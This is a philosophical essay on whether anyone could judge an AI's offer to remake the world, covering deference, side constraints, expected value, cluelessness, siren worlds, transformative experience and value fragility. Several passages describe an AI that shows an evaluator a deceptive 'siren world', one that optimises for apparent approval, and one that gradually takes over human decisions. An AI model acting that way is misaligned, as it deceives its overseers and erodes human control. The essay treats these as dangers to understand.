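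You could test the AI on cases where you are already confident, such as slavery. But an AI that gets those right may still give terrible answers where you have no opinion, which is where you wanted help. Its intelligence is also weak evidence that its preferences are good. MIRI holds that a mind can combine almost any set of preferences with great intelligence, so a brilliant AI might aim only to make paperclips. Repeated testing can even make things worse. Arbital warns that if the builders keep revising the AI's procedure until they like its answer, they will probably stop at the first answer whose remaining flaws are all hidden.

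*Superintelligence 20*, a reading group's notes on Bostrom's book, quotes a more basic objection to deference from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. If the machine worked out the true theory of morality and concluded that it should exterminate humanity and replace us with a worthier species, Davis thinks we would be entitled to resist, however wise the decision was. He would feel safer with a superintelligence guided by the morality of 2014, or even of 1700, than with one that worked out morality for itself.

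Someone who favours CEV can answer that their AI would exterminate humanity only if humanity's idealised preferences called for it. This reduces the worry but doesn't remove it, as galaxy Joe's mirrored machines showed. Davis's willingness to go back to 1700 is harder to accept, because many people then saw nothing wrong with slavery. He seems to like 1700 because he knows roughly what he would get, whereas he can't describe the alternative.

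Yudkowsky would trust an incomprehensible judge more to forbid an action than to order one. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody now can understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but probably a good reason not to let anyone destroy existing cheesecakes. Ruling out a small part of the future takes less influence than steering everyone into one.

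This makes sense for warnings, because obeying one keeps you in a world you already know something about. But the recipient is deciding whether to let the AI remake everything, so he needs to trust a recommendation to make a very large change.

One safeguard is a Last Judge, a person who sees what the AI is about to do and can veto it but can't change it. Thomas Cederborg argues in *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* that it would still be urgent to work out what the AI should aim at, because he thinks nobody can reliably tell a good aim from one that would lead to something far worse than extinction if the AI achieved it. The Last Judge also has to look at the world the AI would create before deciding, so this safeguard still requires a description of that world, which deference seemed to make unnecessary.

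If you had good evidence that a judge was reliable, its recommendation would be evidence that the world was good, and it could be rational to accept its choice without seeing the world yourself. But that wouldn't make the choice permissible, because the people who have to live with it haven't agreed to trust the same judge, and their agreement matters just as a patient's consent does even when the surgeon is nearly always right.

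### What you may not do, whatever follows

Some acts may be wrong whatever world they lead to. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick treated rights as side constraints, which limit what you may do in pursuit of any goal. He contrasted this with aiming to minimise violations of rights. Suppose a mob is killing people because of a crime, and you could calm it by punishing a man you know to be innocent. If your goal is to minimise violations, you should punish him, because the mob will otherwise violate the rights of many others, but you may not if his right is a side constraint.

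Rawls takes a similar view of institutions. He says justice gives each person an inviolability that even the welfare of society as a whole cannot override. He and Nozick disagreed about much else, including whether the state may redistribute wealth.

Side constraints can settle some versions of the offer. If the AI would begin by killing everyone who might object, you can refuse without knowing what the finished world would look like. But you still need to know what the AI would do to people to create that world.

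The recipient might therefore give the AI a rule instead of describing the world they want. The AI may choose any world it can reach without killing, threatening or altering anybody against their will. An AI with unlimited precision could follow this rule exactly, but people will also object to changes that do none of these things to them, such as a new city on an empty plain or the end of a tradition they love. Treating every unwanted change as a violation of somebody's rights would rule out almost everything, so the recipient has to say which changes count. That requires describing a fair amount of how people in the new world may treat one another.

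The finite version adds risk. Suppose you allow the AI to do anything that has no more than a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone, which is a smaller risk than people impose on one another when they drive. If the AI does a billion things a day at that level of risk, it will kill about a thousand people a day on average. If you forbid all risk instead, the AI can't do anything.

Nozick left open whether you may break a side constraint to prevent what he called "catastrophic moral horror". If you may, you can't judge the offer without knowing what happens if you refuse. For example, you might be permitted to break a constraint against accepting if the offer would go to a torturer next.

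Side constraints are mainly useful for showing that an act is impermissible. Even if the AI breaks none of them, accepting it may be wrong for other reasons, and the new world may be a bad one. For example, the AI could respect everyone's rights and still leave them all lonely and bored. A recipient who cares only about getting what he wants may also have no reason to obey the constraints.

### Betting on worlds you can't picture

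Expected utility theory is meant for people who have to decide without knowing what will happen, so you could try it on the offer.

You can decide whether to accept without picturing any of the possible worlds, using only their probabilities and values. Suppose the present world is worth 20, and you think accepting would give a 0.6 chance of a world worth 100, a 0.3 chance of one worth 10, and a 0.1 chance of one worth −1000. The expected value of accepting is 60 + 3 − 100 = −37, so you should refuse. If 0.08 of the probability moves from the worst world to the best, the expected value becomes 68 + 3 − 20 = 51, so you should accept.

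You can see how delicate this is by calling the chance of the worst world q. The chance of the best world is then 0.7 − q, and the expected value of accepting is

100(0.7 − q) + 3 − 1000q = 73 − 1100q.

Each percentage point of probability that you move from the best world to the worst lowers the expected value by 11. Accepting beats the present world only if q, the chance of disaster, is less than about 0.048, or roughly 5 per cent. Few people could say with any confidence whether the chance is that low.

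You need to justify the values as well as the probabilities. In the standard theory, the values represent which gambles you would take. If you value these worlds at 100, 20 and −1000, you would swap the present world for a gamble between the best and the worst only if the chance of the worst was below about 7 per cent. To know whether you would, you need some idea of how bad the worst world is. If its value is really −5000, the second calculation gives −29 instead of 51. Each value is a very short description of a world, so you have to know something about that world to assign it.

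In a note added to Arbital's article in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts a point of Cederborg's that depends on similar arithmetic. It concerns a way of bargaining over the future in which each person has an equal chance of becoming dictator if the talks fail. Suppose 1 per cent of people truly want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Even if all the others would create heaven, the expected value of failed talks is 0.99 − 1, or slightly below zero. The 1 per cent could then demand the entire future in return for not creating hell. For the recipient, then, a small chance of terrible values can cancel a large chance of excellent ones.

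You can use an expected value to show that accepting is rational for someone who holds those probabilities and values, but not to show that the world will be good. None of the three worlds is worth 51, and someone who accepts because of that figure may still get the one worth −1000. Even if accepting is rational, it may not be permissible, because you would be betting with other people's lives, and a good bet doesn't entitle you to stake your neighbour's house as it might your own.

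### Where would the probabilities come from?

Insurers know how often houses burn down because many have, but nobody has ever received this offer. Successful revolutions are a possible comparison, and Yudkowsky writes that most of them fail at being nice and go on to wreak havoc. Revolutionaries usually have to fight for power and then defend it. The recipient doesn't, which might make him gentler, but he also won't meet the resistance that revolutionaries run into when they make mistakes. You could therefore use the same history to argue for a higher or a lower q.

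If you have no evidence, you might give every possibility the same probability. The expected value of the three worlds above is then about −297. But if you split the best world into two, one where people stay on Earth and one where they spread to other stars, both worth 100, there are four possibilities and the expected value rises to −197.5. If you split the best world thirteen ways, the expected value is just above 20 and you should accept, even though you have only divided the good outcomes more finely.

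Philosophers have argued about a more general version of this problem, which they call cluelessness. In "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000), James Lenman imagines a bandit in what is now southern Germany, around 100 BC, who kills everyone in a village except a pregnant woman, whom he spares on a whim. She turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Sparing her seemed plainly better than killing her, and nobody alive then could have known otherwise. Lenman argues that ordinary acts have effects like this too, because they change who meets whom and therefore who is born. The effects you can foresee are a tiny part of the total, and he doubts that they tell you much about the rest.

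A common reply is that the unforeseeable effects cancel out. Helping someone across the road might lead to a future tyrant's birth, but so might walking past. In "Cluelessness" (2016), Hilary Greaves largely accepts this reply for simple cases, where you have no more reason to expect the disaster from one act than from the other. She thinks it fails in complex cases, where some specific reasons favor one act, others favor the alternative, and you have no clear way to weigh them.

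The offer seems to be a complex case. The AI might end disease and prevent wars, or it might make one person's mistakes permanent. These possibilities aren't symmetrical, so you can't assume they cancel out. Even if the AI had unlimited power and gave you exactly the next hundred years you described, the following million years could depend on details you never thought about. If its power were limited, you couldn't count on even the first hundred.

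Tyler Cowen, the economist whom Yudkowsky imagined holding the ring, defended judging acts by their consequences in "The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism" (2006). He argued that uncertainty about the distant future is a much less convincing reason for inaction when the immediate benefit is very large. The AI could offer such a benefit by saving the tens of millions of people who die every year. But the same power could also do far more long-run damage than anything in Cowen's examples. His argument is most persuasive for something like a cure that changes little else.

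You could also use a range of probabilities instead of an exact one. Suppose you can say only that q is between 0.02 and 0.1. The expected value of accepting then ranges from 51 down to −37, and the value of refusing, 20, falls within that range. In "Maximal Cluelessness" (2021), Andreas Mogensen considers a rule on which you may choose an option unless some alternative does better on every probability you take seriously. Here, that rule permits both accepting and refusing. Mogensen argues that it may not even require you to prefer a charity that prevents malaria to one that grants wishes to sick children, which many people will take as a reason to doubt the rule.

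A more cautious rule is to choose the option with the better worst case. Accepting could be worth as little as −37, and refusing is worth 20, so you refuse. But the fixed value of 20 ignores uncertainty about the present world's future. If the expected value of refusing could be as low as −100, you accept under the same rule.

Lenman took cluelessness as a reason not to let consequences guide us in this way. In "The Paralysis Argument" (2021), William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen argue that side constraints don't easily avoid the problem, even though you can keep a promise or refrain from killing without forecasting the next thousand years. If you drive to the shops, you slightly change the timing of other people's lives, and so you cause some deaths in the distant future and prevent others. Someone who thinks it is worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one seems to have a reason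 to stay at home. Defenders of constraints may reply that these distant deaths aren't harms you do in the relevant sense, which seems plausible for a trip to the shops but less so for someone who deliberately remakes the world.

You may still be able to tell which changes would help. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) take a "vector field" approach. They ask which considerations deserve extra weight because superintelligence may arrive, without first settling what the ideal policy would be. In the earlier example, moving a percentage point of probability from the worst world to the best is worth 11 whether q starts at 2 per cent or 10. So the recipient has good reason to ask for safeguards against disaster even if he has no idea how likely disaster is. But he won't know whether to accept until he can say whether q is above or below 5 per cent. Asking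 the AI what it is going to build before he lets it start would help him work that out.

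## If the world were described to you, could you trust your verdict?

Suppose that before you accept, the AI shows you the world it would create, lets you look anywhere in it, and answers your questions truthfully. You would no longer be betting on a world you couldn't picture, but you could still turn down a wonderful world or accept a terrible one.

### Good worlds that look bad

People tend not to like the ideal societies that writers describe to them. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, the charity researcher Holden Karnofsky reports that he collected such descriptions, wrote some more, and had several hundred people rate them on a five-point scale. None averaged as high as 4. In the highest-rated one, which resembled a proposal of Nozick's, people may do whatever they like as long as they leave others alone, and technology has made everyone rich enough to enjoy that freedom. Karnofsky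 hadn't expected it to win, since most of the respondents were on the political left. A description centred on government did very badly.

The winning description also states that everyone feels happy and fulfilled and has strong friendships. This makes a favorable verdict more likely, because readers can't conclude that the people are lonely. Still, a version that left out the happiness and the wealth came third.

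Karnofsky thinks utopias nearly always sound dull, homogeneous and alien. One of his examples is *Walden Two*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's 1948 novel about a planned community. Its members work about four hours a day, have plenty to eat, and fill the rest of their time with things like music, chess and tennis. Each of these sounds like an improvement on most people's lives. But when Karnofsky pictures the place, he sees fake smiles and people half-heartedly playing tennis, wondering what it is all for.

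He says a utopia sounds dull because it lacks conflict. People grow close by getting through difficulties together, and a lot of humour is at somebody's expense. It sounds homogeneous because a writer can describe only a few ways of living, and readers imagine everyone living like that. It sounds alien because the description leaves out many things you value about your own life but have never put into words, so you feel that something is missing.

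Karnofsky concludes that good worlds are hard to describe, not that they are impossible. He points out that today's world could easily sound horrible to most people who lived a thousand years ago. But some reactions may be correct. For example, a world where nobody ever has to struggle may really be dull. You could ask the AI to show you a year in the life of someone you would expect to be bored there, and see whether they are. Such detail would also make the world look less uniform, though it might well look stranger.

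Yudkowsky expects even a good future to seem strange to us. In *Eutopia is Scary* (2009), he imagines bringing Benjamin Franklin from the eighteenth century to the early twenty-first. Franklin was clever and forward-looking, so he would probably agree that life had improved, but Yudkowsky thinks the present would also amaze, disgust and frighten him. The improvements in a good future would do the same to us, even if it had no dark secret.

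You can't judge a world by whether it shocks you. A much better world probably would, but so would a much worse one, and there are far more ways for a world to get worse. Yudkowsky himself calls "I shock you therefore I'm right" an especially annoying non sequitur. Our approval of the changes since Franklin's time isn't very strong evidence that they were improvements either, because we grew up with them. Franklin's approval would be better evidence. He lost a four-year-old son to smallpox, and he wouldn't need modern values to be glad the disease no longer exists.

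You may also recognise that a world is good but miss most of what makes it good. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom (Khatchadourian, 2015), he imagines great apes deciding whether to evolve into humans. One advantage they see is that they could have a lot of bananas. Humans can have unlimited bananas, Bostrom says, "but there is more to the human condition than that."

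If the apes judge only by the number of bananas, they happen to favour becoming human. But if they could have become a species with twice as many bananas and no language or music, they would have chosen that instead.

### What ants would approve

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines judges with far fewer ideas. He supposes that ants have somehow got humans to do what ants want, as ants understand it, and writes short memoirs in the voices of those humans.

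In the first memoir, humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. When a disease starts killing the ants, the humans go on building bridges, because the ants had no concept of medicine and so never wanted any. In a later one, the humans have studied the disease and know that a fungus causes it. But they are allowed to do only things that an ant could recognise, so they lead infected ants away from the colony and never develop an antifungal, and many colonies collapse.

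Another memoir describes humans who get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters near an ant colony. They breed anteaters on enormous farms, drop them beside the colony one at a time, and spear them, usually before they have eaten many ants. An ant would see only a monster and the protectors who killed it. The humans couldn't explain the farms to the ants even if they tried.

If ants had to approve these plans, they would have no reason to approve the antifungal, and they might be delighted with the guards.

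Conitzer also imagines a human Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences, which works out what ants would want if they knew what humans know. After some controversy, it decides that certain ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that there is a fact about what ants would want in this case, because an ant that understood relativity would have to be a very different creature. Rosati raised the same worry about fully informed people, and it seems even harder to answer for ants.

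People are better placed than ants, at least for now, because they can ask questions, do experiments and teach one another. Conitzer considers whether, with enough help from AI, they could come to understand everything important, but he sees no grounds for confidence. He notes that after a century people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics.

But you can sometimes judge a treatment without understanding it, just as you can count a surgeon's recovered patients without understanding her methods. Judging by results would have saved the colonies, if ants could compare treated colonies with untreated ones. It wouldn't have exposed the guards, because their results look excellent until you ask where the anteaters are coming from.

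### Bad worlds that look good

Unlike the humans on the anteater farms, the evil AI in a thought experiment by the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong is trying to fool you. It has to show you possible worlds and then build whichever one you approve, exactly as shown. It can do harm only through its choice of worlds to show you, so it designs what Armstrong called a siren world, which is irresistible to anyone who inspects it and full of hidden suffering.

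Such a world might look odd and rather frightening at first. As you explore it, you keep finding support for half-formed ideas about the good life that you could never express. Whenever you have a doubt, a closer look removes it, and you come to feel you are learning what goodness is. But the world also contains suffering, in a part too complicated for you ever to examine.

Yudkowsky had a milder experience of this kind with no AI involved. In *Eutopia is Scary*, he describes inventing a fictional future by adding every arguably good idea that offended him. For example, people there don't discuss science in public, for the same reason you don't tell someone how a film ends. He meant to feel out of place in this world, but he found it so seductive that he had to work hard to resist it, and he began to think that textbooks might really take the fun out of science. He may have learned something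 or he may have talked himself into it, and it is hard to see how he could tell which.

The AI in the offer is faithful, but siren worlds could still be a problem because, as Armstrong saw, they don't depend on an evil designer. If they are possible, anyone who searches every possible world for the one you would most readily approve may find a siren world. The search may also find what he called marketing worlds, which seem much better than they are, though they needn't hide anything terrible. Compare a world of people happily getting on with their lives and a world of puppets that act however their controller likes. Whatever signs of happiness you look for, the controller can make the puppets show more of them than the happy people, who have no reason to keep telling visitors that they are happy.

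So a faithful AI should look for the world that is best by your preferences, not the one you would like most when you saw it. It would be easy to build an AI that confuses the two, because your reactions are the most obvious evidence of what you prefer.

### The best-looking of a million worlds

You can go wrong even if nobody designs a world to impress you. Give each world a true value, T, and suppose that you misjudge it by some error, E. The value it appears to have is then

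A = T + E.

Let T and E be independent standard normal variables. Each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and knowing one doesn't help you predict the other. Your errors are then typically as large as the real differences between worlds.

The variance of A is 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. If you draw a million numbers from a standard normal distribution, the largest is about 4.86 on average. The best-looking of a million worlds will appear to be worth about 4.86 × 1.41, or 6.9. But T and E contribute equally to the variation in A, so worlds with an apparent value of A have an average true value of A/2, and the world you pick is worth about 3.4 on average.

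You would be disappointed, but you would have done well, since a world chosen at random is worth 0 on average. Searching more worlds would help, since the best-looking of a trillion would appear to be worth about 10 and actually be worth about 5. Even if your errors were typically three times as large, the best-looking of a million would still be worth about 1.5, although it would appear to be worth about 15.

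These results depend on the bell curve, which makes huge errors almost impossible. Suppose instead your errors have heavy tails, so extreme ones are rare but do occur. A standard example is the Cauchy distribution. Its curve also has a single hump in the middle, but about one error in 300 is greater than 100. Among a million worlds, the largest error will probably be in the hundreds of thousands.

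Hardly any of the million worlds has a true value above 5, so the true values now make almost no difference to which world looks best. You choose the one you have overrated most. Since your errors are unrelated to the true values, that world is worth about 0 on average, no better than a random choice. Searching a trillion worlds wouldn't help. With siren worlds you would do worse than 0, because you would most overrate the worlds with the worst hidden flaws.

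If the true values of the possible worlds have heavy tails and your errors in judging them don't, the best-looking world will be close to the best one. If both have equally heavy tails, a world that looks astonishing has about an even chance of being so. Nobody knows which case applies to the AI's offer, though very large errors seem likely for worlds unlike any you have lived in.

Armstrong's advice was to stop looking for the most attractive world and settle for one that seems good enough. In the example with Cauchy errors, if you choose at random among worlds that appear to be worth between 2 and 3, your choice will really be worth about 0.7 on average, compared with 0 for the best-looking world. You could also search fewer worlds, but if you search too few, none of them may be any good.

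### Worlds you might have to live in first

A longer look might correct some of these errors, but the philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that you can't judge the value of certain experiences until you have had them. The *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* gives her example of durian, a fruit that people either love or despise. People can tell you it smells like dead rats, but you won't know how it tastes, or how much you value the taste, until you try it. Paul calls this an epistemic transformation. Some experiences also transform you personally by changing what you care about most. Having a first child, her main example, usually does both.

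Daniel Villiger's survey of the debate, *Transformative Experience* (2024), explains why this is a problem for anyone who chooses by expected value. Paul thinks part of an outcome's value is what it would be like for you, and that you work this out by imagining it. But you can't imagine an experience of a kind you have never had, so you can't calculate its expected value. If the experience would also change your preferences, you don't know whether to go by the old ones or the new ones.

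A remade world might be full of such experiences. In *Visualizing Utopia*, Karnofsky imagines a work of art that takes you through about fifty years of a fictional person's life, including a long marriage that slowly falls apart. Soon after the divorce, you wander into a bar and hear a song that perfectly fits the moment. People in this world call the whole experience a "song". You can understand this description and still not know whether you would like living among people who do this for entertainment.

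Some philosophers reply that people know more beforehand than Paul allows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Elizabeth Harman argues that looking after a much younger sibling teaches you something about being a parent. Amy Kind thinks imagining parenthood is harder than imagining babysitting but the same kind of task. Paul answered Harman that someone with enough similar experience may already have had the transformative one. But then Paul's argument applies to fewer people, since many future parents have looked after children. Her argument fits the AI's offer better, because a remade world could contain things unlike anything anyone has experienced.

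You could also rely on other people's reports. Villiger describes several models of choice that use such testimony, as well as a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli (2022), which found that people predict their feelings about transformative events no worse than about familiar ones. Nobody has lived in the new world yet, but the AI could predict what its inhabitants would say, or how you would rate it after ten years. Such predictions would be enough to decide whether to try durian. But if the new world changes what people care about, a high rating may show only that the change succeeded, as it might with Parfit's addictive drug.

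Yoaav Isaacs argues that transformative choices pose no special problem for standard decision theory, because you act on your present preferences and treat what you don't know as ordinary uncertainty. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't much help the recipient, who still has to turn his uncertainty into numbers.

Paul's own solution was that you can choose an experience to find out what it is like, whether or not it turns out well. That is a good reason to try durian but a very bad one for remaking the world for everyone.

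Other critics say what an experience is like for you needn't determine your choice. You might have a child because you think raising one is worthwhile, even if you can't tell how much you will enjoy it. Paul set such values aside because she was interested in personal choices. The recipient can't ignore them, because he is choosing for billions of people and his own enjoyment is a tiny part of the result. He may not be able to imagine what the new world would be like for them, but he can find out whether they would have enough to eat. Villiger thinks the unknown part of an outcome's value can always outweigh the known part. If so, knowing that everybody eats is useful but isn't enough to justify saying yes.

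### Small steps

If you can't judge a world until people live in it, you could build it a little at a time and see how they get on. The philosopher Karl Popper defended this approach to politics in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He opposed "utopian engineering", in which rulers design an ideal society and rebuild everything to match. He preferred "piecemeal engineering", which changes one institution at a time and aims to remove the worst evils rather than achieve the greatest good.

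Popper thought that piecemeal reformers can learn from their mistakes. If a country changes only its health insurance system and people can no longer get treatment, the cause is fairly clear, and the government can change the system again. If the country changes everything at once, nobody can tell which change did the damage.

Popper also thought that rebuilding a whole society from a blueprint requires strong rule by a few people. The rebuilding upsets many people, and rulers who mean to finish it have to ignore many complaints. Some of these will be reasonable, so even a benevolent dictator will find it hard to learn whether his measures are working. People also disagree about the ideal society, and Popper saw no rational way to settle such disagreements, so he expected utopians to settle them by force. He thought it much easier to agree that a particular evil, such as hunger, should be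 ended.

Some of this argument depends on human weaknesses that a faithful AI could overcome by listening to every complaint and tracing every effect to its cause. But if Paul is even partly right, people still have to try a new way of living before anyone can be confident that it suits them, and Popper's method lets them do that.

Small steps also have drawbacks. Some good changes work only if everyone makes them together. Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in a single morning in 1967, and a gradual switch would have killed people. A small step can also be permanent. If the new world contains people who wouldn't otherwise have existed, you can't go back to the old one without affecting them. Other steps do harm that nobody notices for decades, as the use of asbestos in buildings did.

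People also get used to change. In *Visualizing Utopia*, Karnofsky observes that the modern world would horrify many people from three hundred years ago, but that someone who lived through all three centuries might feel fine about it. He takes this as a point in favour of gradual change, but people adapt to bad changes as well as good ones. Suppose that each year the AI takes over 2 per cent of the decisions people still make for themselves, because it decides better. Nobody minds much, since each year is almost the same as the last. After fifty years, people make only about 36 per cent of the decisions they once made (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36). They may be happy to continue, although most of them would have refused if the AI had proposed the whole change at the start.

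To guard against this, you would have to compare each new stage with the beginning as well as with the stage before. It would help to leave some places unchanged so that people could see what the world used to be like. Reversible steps make judgement more reliable only if someone remembers what they are judging against and can still turn back.

Going slowly also leads to deaths, since a great many people would die waiting for a ten-year trial of a cure for most diseases to finish. Popper's advice to begin with the worst evils helps here, because the most urgent changes are often the easiest to judge.

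### What you can judge reliably

Karnofsky's survey supports judging a world partly by its individual features. No complete utopia reached an average of 4 out of 5, but "no one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and "there is no discrimination by race or gender" each scored at least 4.5. People can agree and still be wrong, but you can see that starvation is bad for someone without sharing their tastes or knowing how they spend their time.

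In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, which Karnofsky also discusses, a character called the Savage rejects a comfortable, shallow society because he wants poetry, danger and freedom. One of the world's rulers tells him that he is claiming the right to be unhappy, to catch typhoid and to go hungry, and the Savage claims all three. Few readers would go that far. They can be sure that a good life doesn't need typhoid even if they are unsure how much danger it needs.

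Severe suffering is therefore one of the things you can judge most reliably, if you know the facts. A tour of the world might miss the place where the suffering is, so you would have to ask the AI about every being there that can feel anything, including any that don't look like people.

Your verdict should also depend on whether people can leave an arrangement they dislike, and whether they can object to it. These freedoms make up for some of what you failed to foresee, because people who are miserable for a reason that never occurred to you can say so or go somewhere else. But you need to know what would happen to them if they did. A woman with two small children and no money of her own isn't free to leave unless somewhere will take all three of them. And being free to complain doesn't protect people if their complaints never change anything.

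An AI that shapes what people want could make even these answers misleading. Everyone might be free to leave, but never want to. If no one had left for a hundred years, you should want to know why. It would be more reassuring to hear that a few people leave every year and some come back.

If many people are in agony, or can't get away from those who hurt them, you can reject the world without worrying that you're doing so only because it seems strange. If neither is true, you have ruled out many of the worst worlds, but you still don't know how good this one is, and the people who would live there may want very different things from life than you do.

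## How good would one person's chosen world be for everyone else?

Suppose a stranger accepts the offer and his world passes both tests, so nobody in it is in agony and people can get away from anyone who hurts them. You might still find it a poor place to live, because he chose everything else in it to suit himself. How poor depends on how much his values differ from yours, and on what a small difference leads to when an unstoppable machine acts on it.

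### From machines to people

Many people who worry about AI think a machine with a slightly wrong goal would ruin the future. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks what happens if you apply their argument to humans.

A slightly wrong goal may match the right one in familiar situations but be unrelated to it in the strange worlds that an unlimited search turns up, as with an AI that works from an estimate of your preferences. The world that scores highest on the wrong goal may then be worth no more than a random arrangement of matter. Writers on AI call this problem extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it. They call the worthless results paperclips, whatever the results are made of.

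This argument applies to human goals too. Yudkowsky's examples of a ruined future include the endlessly replayed perfect experience and a future that puts people into experience machines, which make them believe they are doing things they aren't. Carlsmith has friends who would be happy with futures like these. If his friends would still be happy with such futures after reflection, then by Yudkowsky's standard they would ruin the future about as thoroughly as an AI that wanted paperclips.

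Reflection might not bring Yudkowsky and these friends together. Carlsmith calls the claim that it would a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who expects the first AI minds to be a mess of badly fitting parts, so that what they end up wanting depends on how they happen to resolve their inner conflicts. Carlsmith thinks this is a fair description of people too. If you are wrong about how much weight a bridge can carry, you may find out when it collapses, but unless there are moral facts, nothing corrects your values in the same way.

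He also borrows a comparison from the blogger Scott Alexander, who likens moral theories to train lines around San Francisco. The lines all follow the same route between Balboa Park and West Oakland, but after that one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map. Similarly, utilitarians and devout believers both think you should give to charity and not rob the poor. But if they could arrange the whole universe, the utilitarians might fill it with rats on heroin and the believers might have everyone singing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

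*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares reflection to a long walk. If two people set off from the same spot in directions that differ by ten degrees, they are less than two metres apart after ten metres, but about seventeen miles apart after a hundred miles. Similarly, people today agree about a good deal partly because they haven't reflected very much yet.

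Carlsmith thinks a great many people would make a world far better than one full of paperclips. He follows this argument to its end to show where its premises lead. They imply that you can't trust anyone else with the machine, or even yourself next year, since by then you may have read a book or fallen in love and come to want something slightly different. So at least one of the premises must be too strong.

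### How much does a small difference cost?

The argument seems weakest where it moves from "slightly different" to "worthless". Suppose Maya has the machine and 100 units of resources to divide between scholarship and friendship. She values each unit at 10 if it goes to scholarship and 9 if it goes to friendship. Tom values them the other way around. If the machine follows Maya's preferences, it will put everything into scholarship, and her world will have no friendship. But Tom still values that world at 900, only a tenth less than the 1,000 he would get from his own ideal world.

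Now suppose Tom thinks that neither is any good without the other, so he multiplies the two amounts instead of adding them. His best world has 50 units of each and is worth 2,500 to him. Maya's best world has no friendship, so it is worth 100 × 0 = 0 to him. Even if she sets aside 10 units for friendship to please him, he gets 90 × 10 = 900, or 36 per cent of his best. Maya's values are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how Tom combines the two amounts.

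Carlsmith agrees that anyone who uses the argument needs to say much more about when two similar goals lead to very different outcomes. He quotes an objection from the researcher Katja Grace, who says you could call human faces fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose hardly looks human. But a machine that learns to draw faces from photographs almost never leaves out the nose. So it matters which errors are likely, as well as which would be disastrous. People have similar bodies, go through childhood and need company, so another person's values are unlikely to leave out friendship altogether. But they may well leave out something you care about and few others do, such as wilderness or prayer.

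A commenter on Carlsmith's essay makes a different objection, that the arrival of powerful beings who don't share your values isn't necessarily bad for you. If it were, population growth would be bad for you too, since every new person reduces your share of the power. But hardly anyone would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people instead of 8 billion. More people means more inventions and trade, and you gain from these even if the inventors have different tastes from yours.

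This is a good objection to the claim that different values are dangerous in themselves. It is less reassuring about the offer, because a baby born in Lagos tomorrow will not have the power to rearrange your life without your consent. She will have to persuade you, pay you or leave you alone. Carlsmith himself thinks much of the danger comes from imagining any single agent as dictator of everything, and that people get along partly because they never have to find out what others would do in that position.

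### Ten things at 80 per cent

Some philosophers think that Tom's second way of valuing things is the right way to value the whole future. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy and free to do nearly anything that doesn't harm others. War is over, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. They then list ways this world could still be a moral disaster without its inhabitants noticing. It might treat conscious computer programs as property or have far fewer people than it should. It might also be full of bliss but lack real achievement, or spend resources on achievement that are wasted if only bliss matters.

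Their suggestion is that the value of a future is roughly the product of many such factors. If a world scores 0.8 out of 1 on each of ten factors, its average is 0.8, which sounds very good. But its value is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11,

or about a ninth of what a perfect world would be worth. If nine factors are perfect and the tenth is 0, the value is 0.

They also work out what happens if the scores are random. Suppose there are five factors, and each one's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The average score is a half, but the expected value of the future is (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03. One future in a thousand scores above 0.48, so you could treat that as about the best anyone can hope for. Only about 1.5 per cent of futures reach half of that. A recipient who has never thought about most of these factors is in much the same position as someone who draws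 the scores at random.

This assumes the factors are independent, and they may not be. Someone careful enough to ask whether computer programs can suffer will probably be careful about other things too. If the five scores always rose and fell together, the expected value would be 1/6, more than five times as high. But a consistently careless recipient would still score low on all five.

The model also assumes that high scores on other factors can't make up for a very low score on one. Moorhouse and MacAskill support this with the example of severe depression, which can spoil nearly everything else in a life that is otherwise going well. This is true of depression but not of every good thing, since plenty of people have excellent lives without any interest in art.

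The way you measure value matters even more. Quantities of value are defined here by the gambles you should prefer. If a world is worth 0.11, you should give it up for a 12 per cent chance of the best feasible world and an 88 per cent chance of extinction. The product model gives that value to a world that is 80 per cent right in every one of ten respects, but most people would surely keep such a world. You could agree with the model about how futures rank and still refuse the gamble. For example, if you took the tenth root of the product, the ranking would stay the same, but this world would be worth 0.8.

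Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion isn't intuitively obvious. They call the opposing views easygoing. One such view is that a rich world where people can live as they like is already close to the best possible. They argue that such views are hard to state plausibly. If value keeps rising in proportion to resources, a society that fills the Milky Way but goes no further achieves one part in 20 billion of what was possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. If there is a limit to how much good a future can contain, but good and bad things are counted separately, a single solar system's worth of suffering among all those galaxies can cancel most of the good.

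You can avoid this by subtracting the bad from the good before you apply the limit. But then a future with a million galaxies of misery, a million galaxies of happiness that offsets it, and one happy solar system could count as mostly great, which also seems wrong. So the easygoing views have problems, though it isn't obvious that these are worse than having to gamble a wonderful world against extinction.

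A low score may not matter much to the people who live in the recipient's world. If everyone in the Milky Way is delighted with life, they lose nothing when other galaxies stay empty. The product model mostly measures how much better things could have been. But some of its factors affect the inhabitants directly. If the recipient wrongly believes that computer programs can't suffer, for example, programs in that world may be left to suffer.

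### What a ruler could spare

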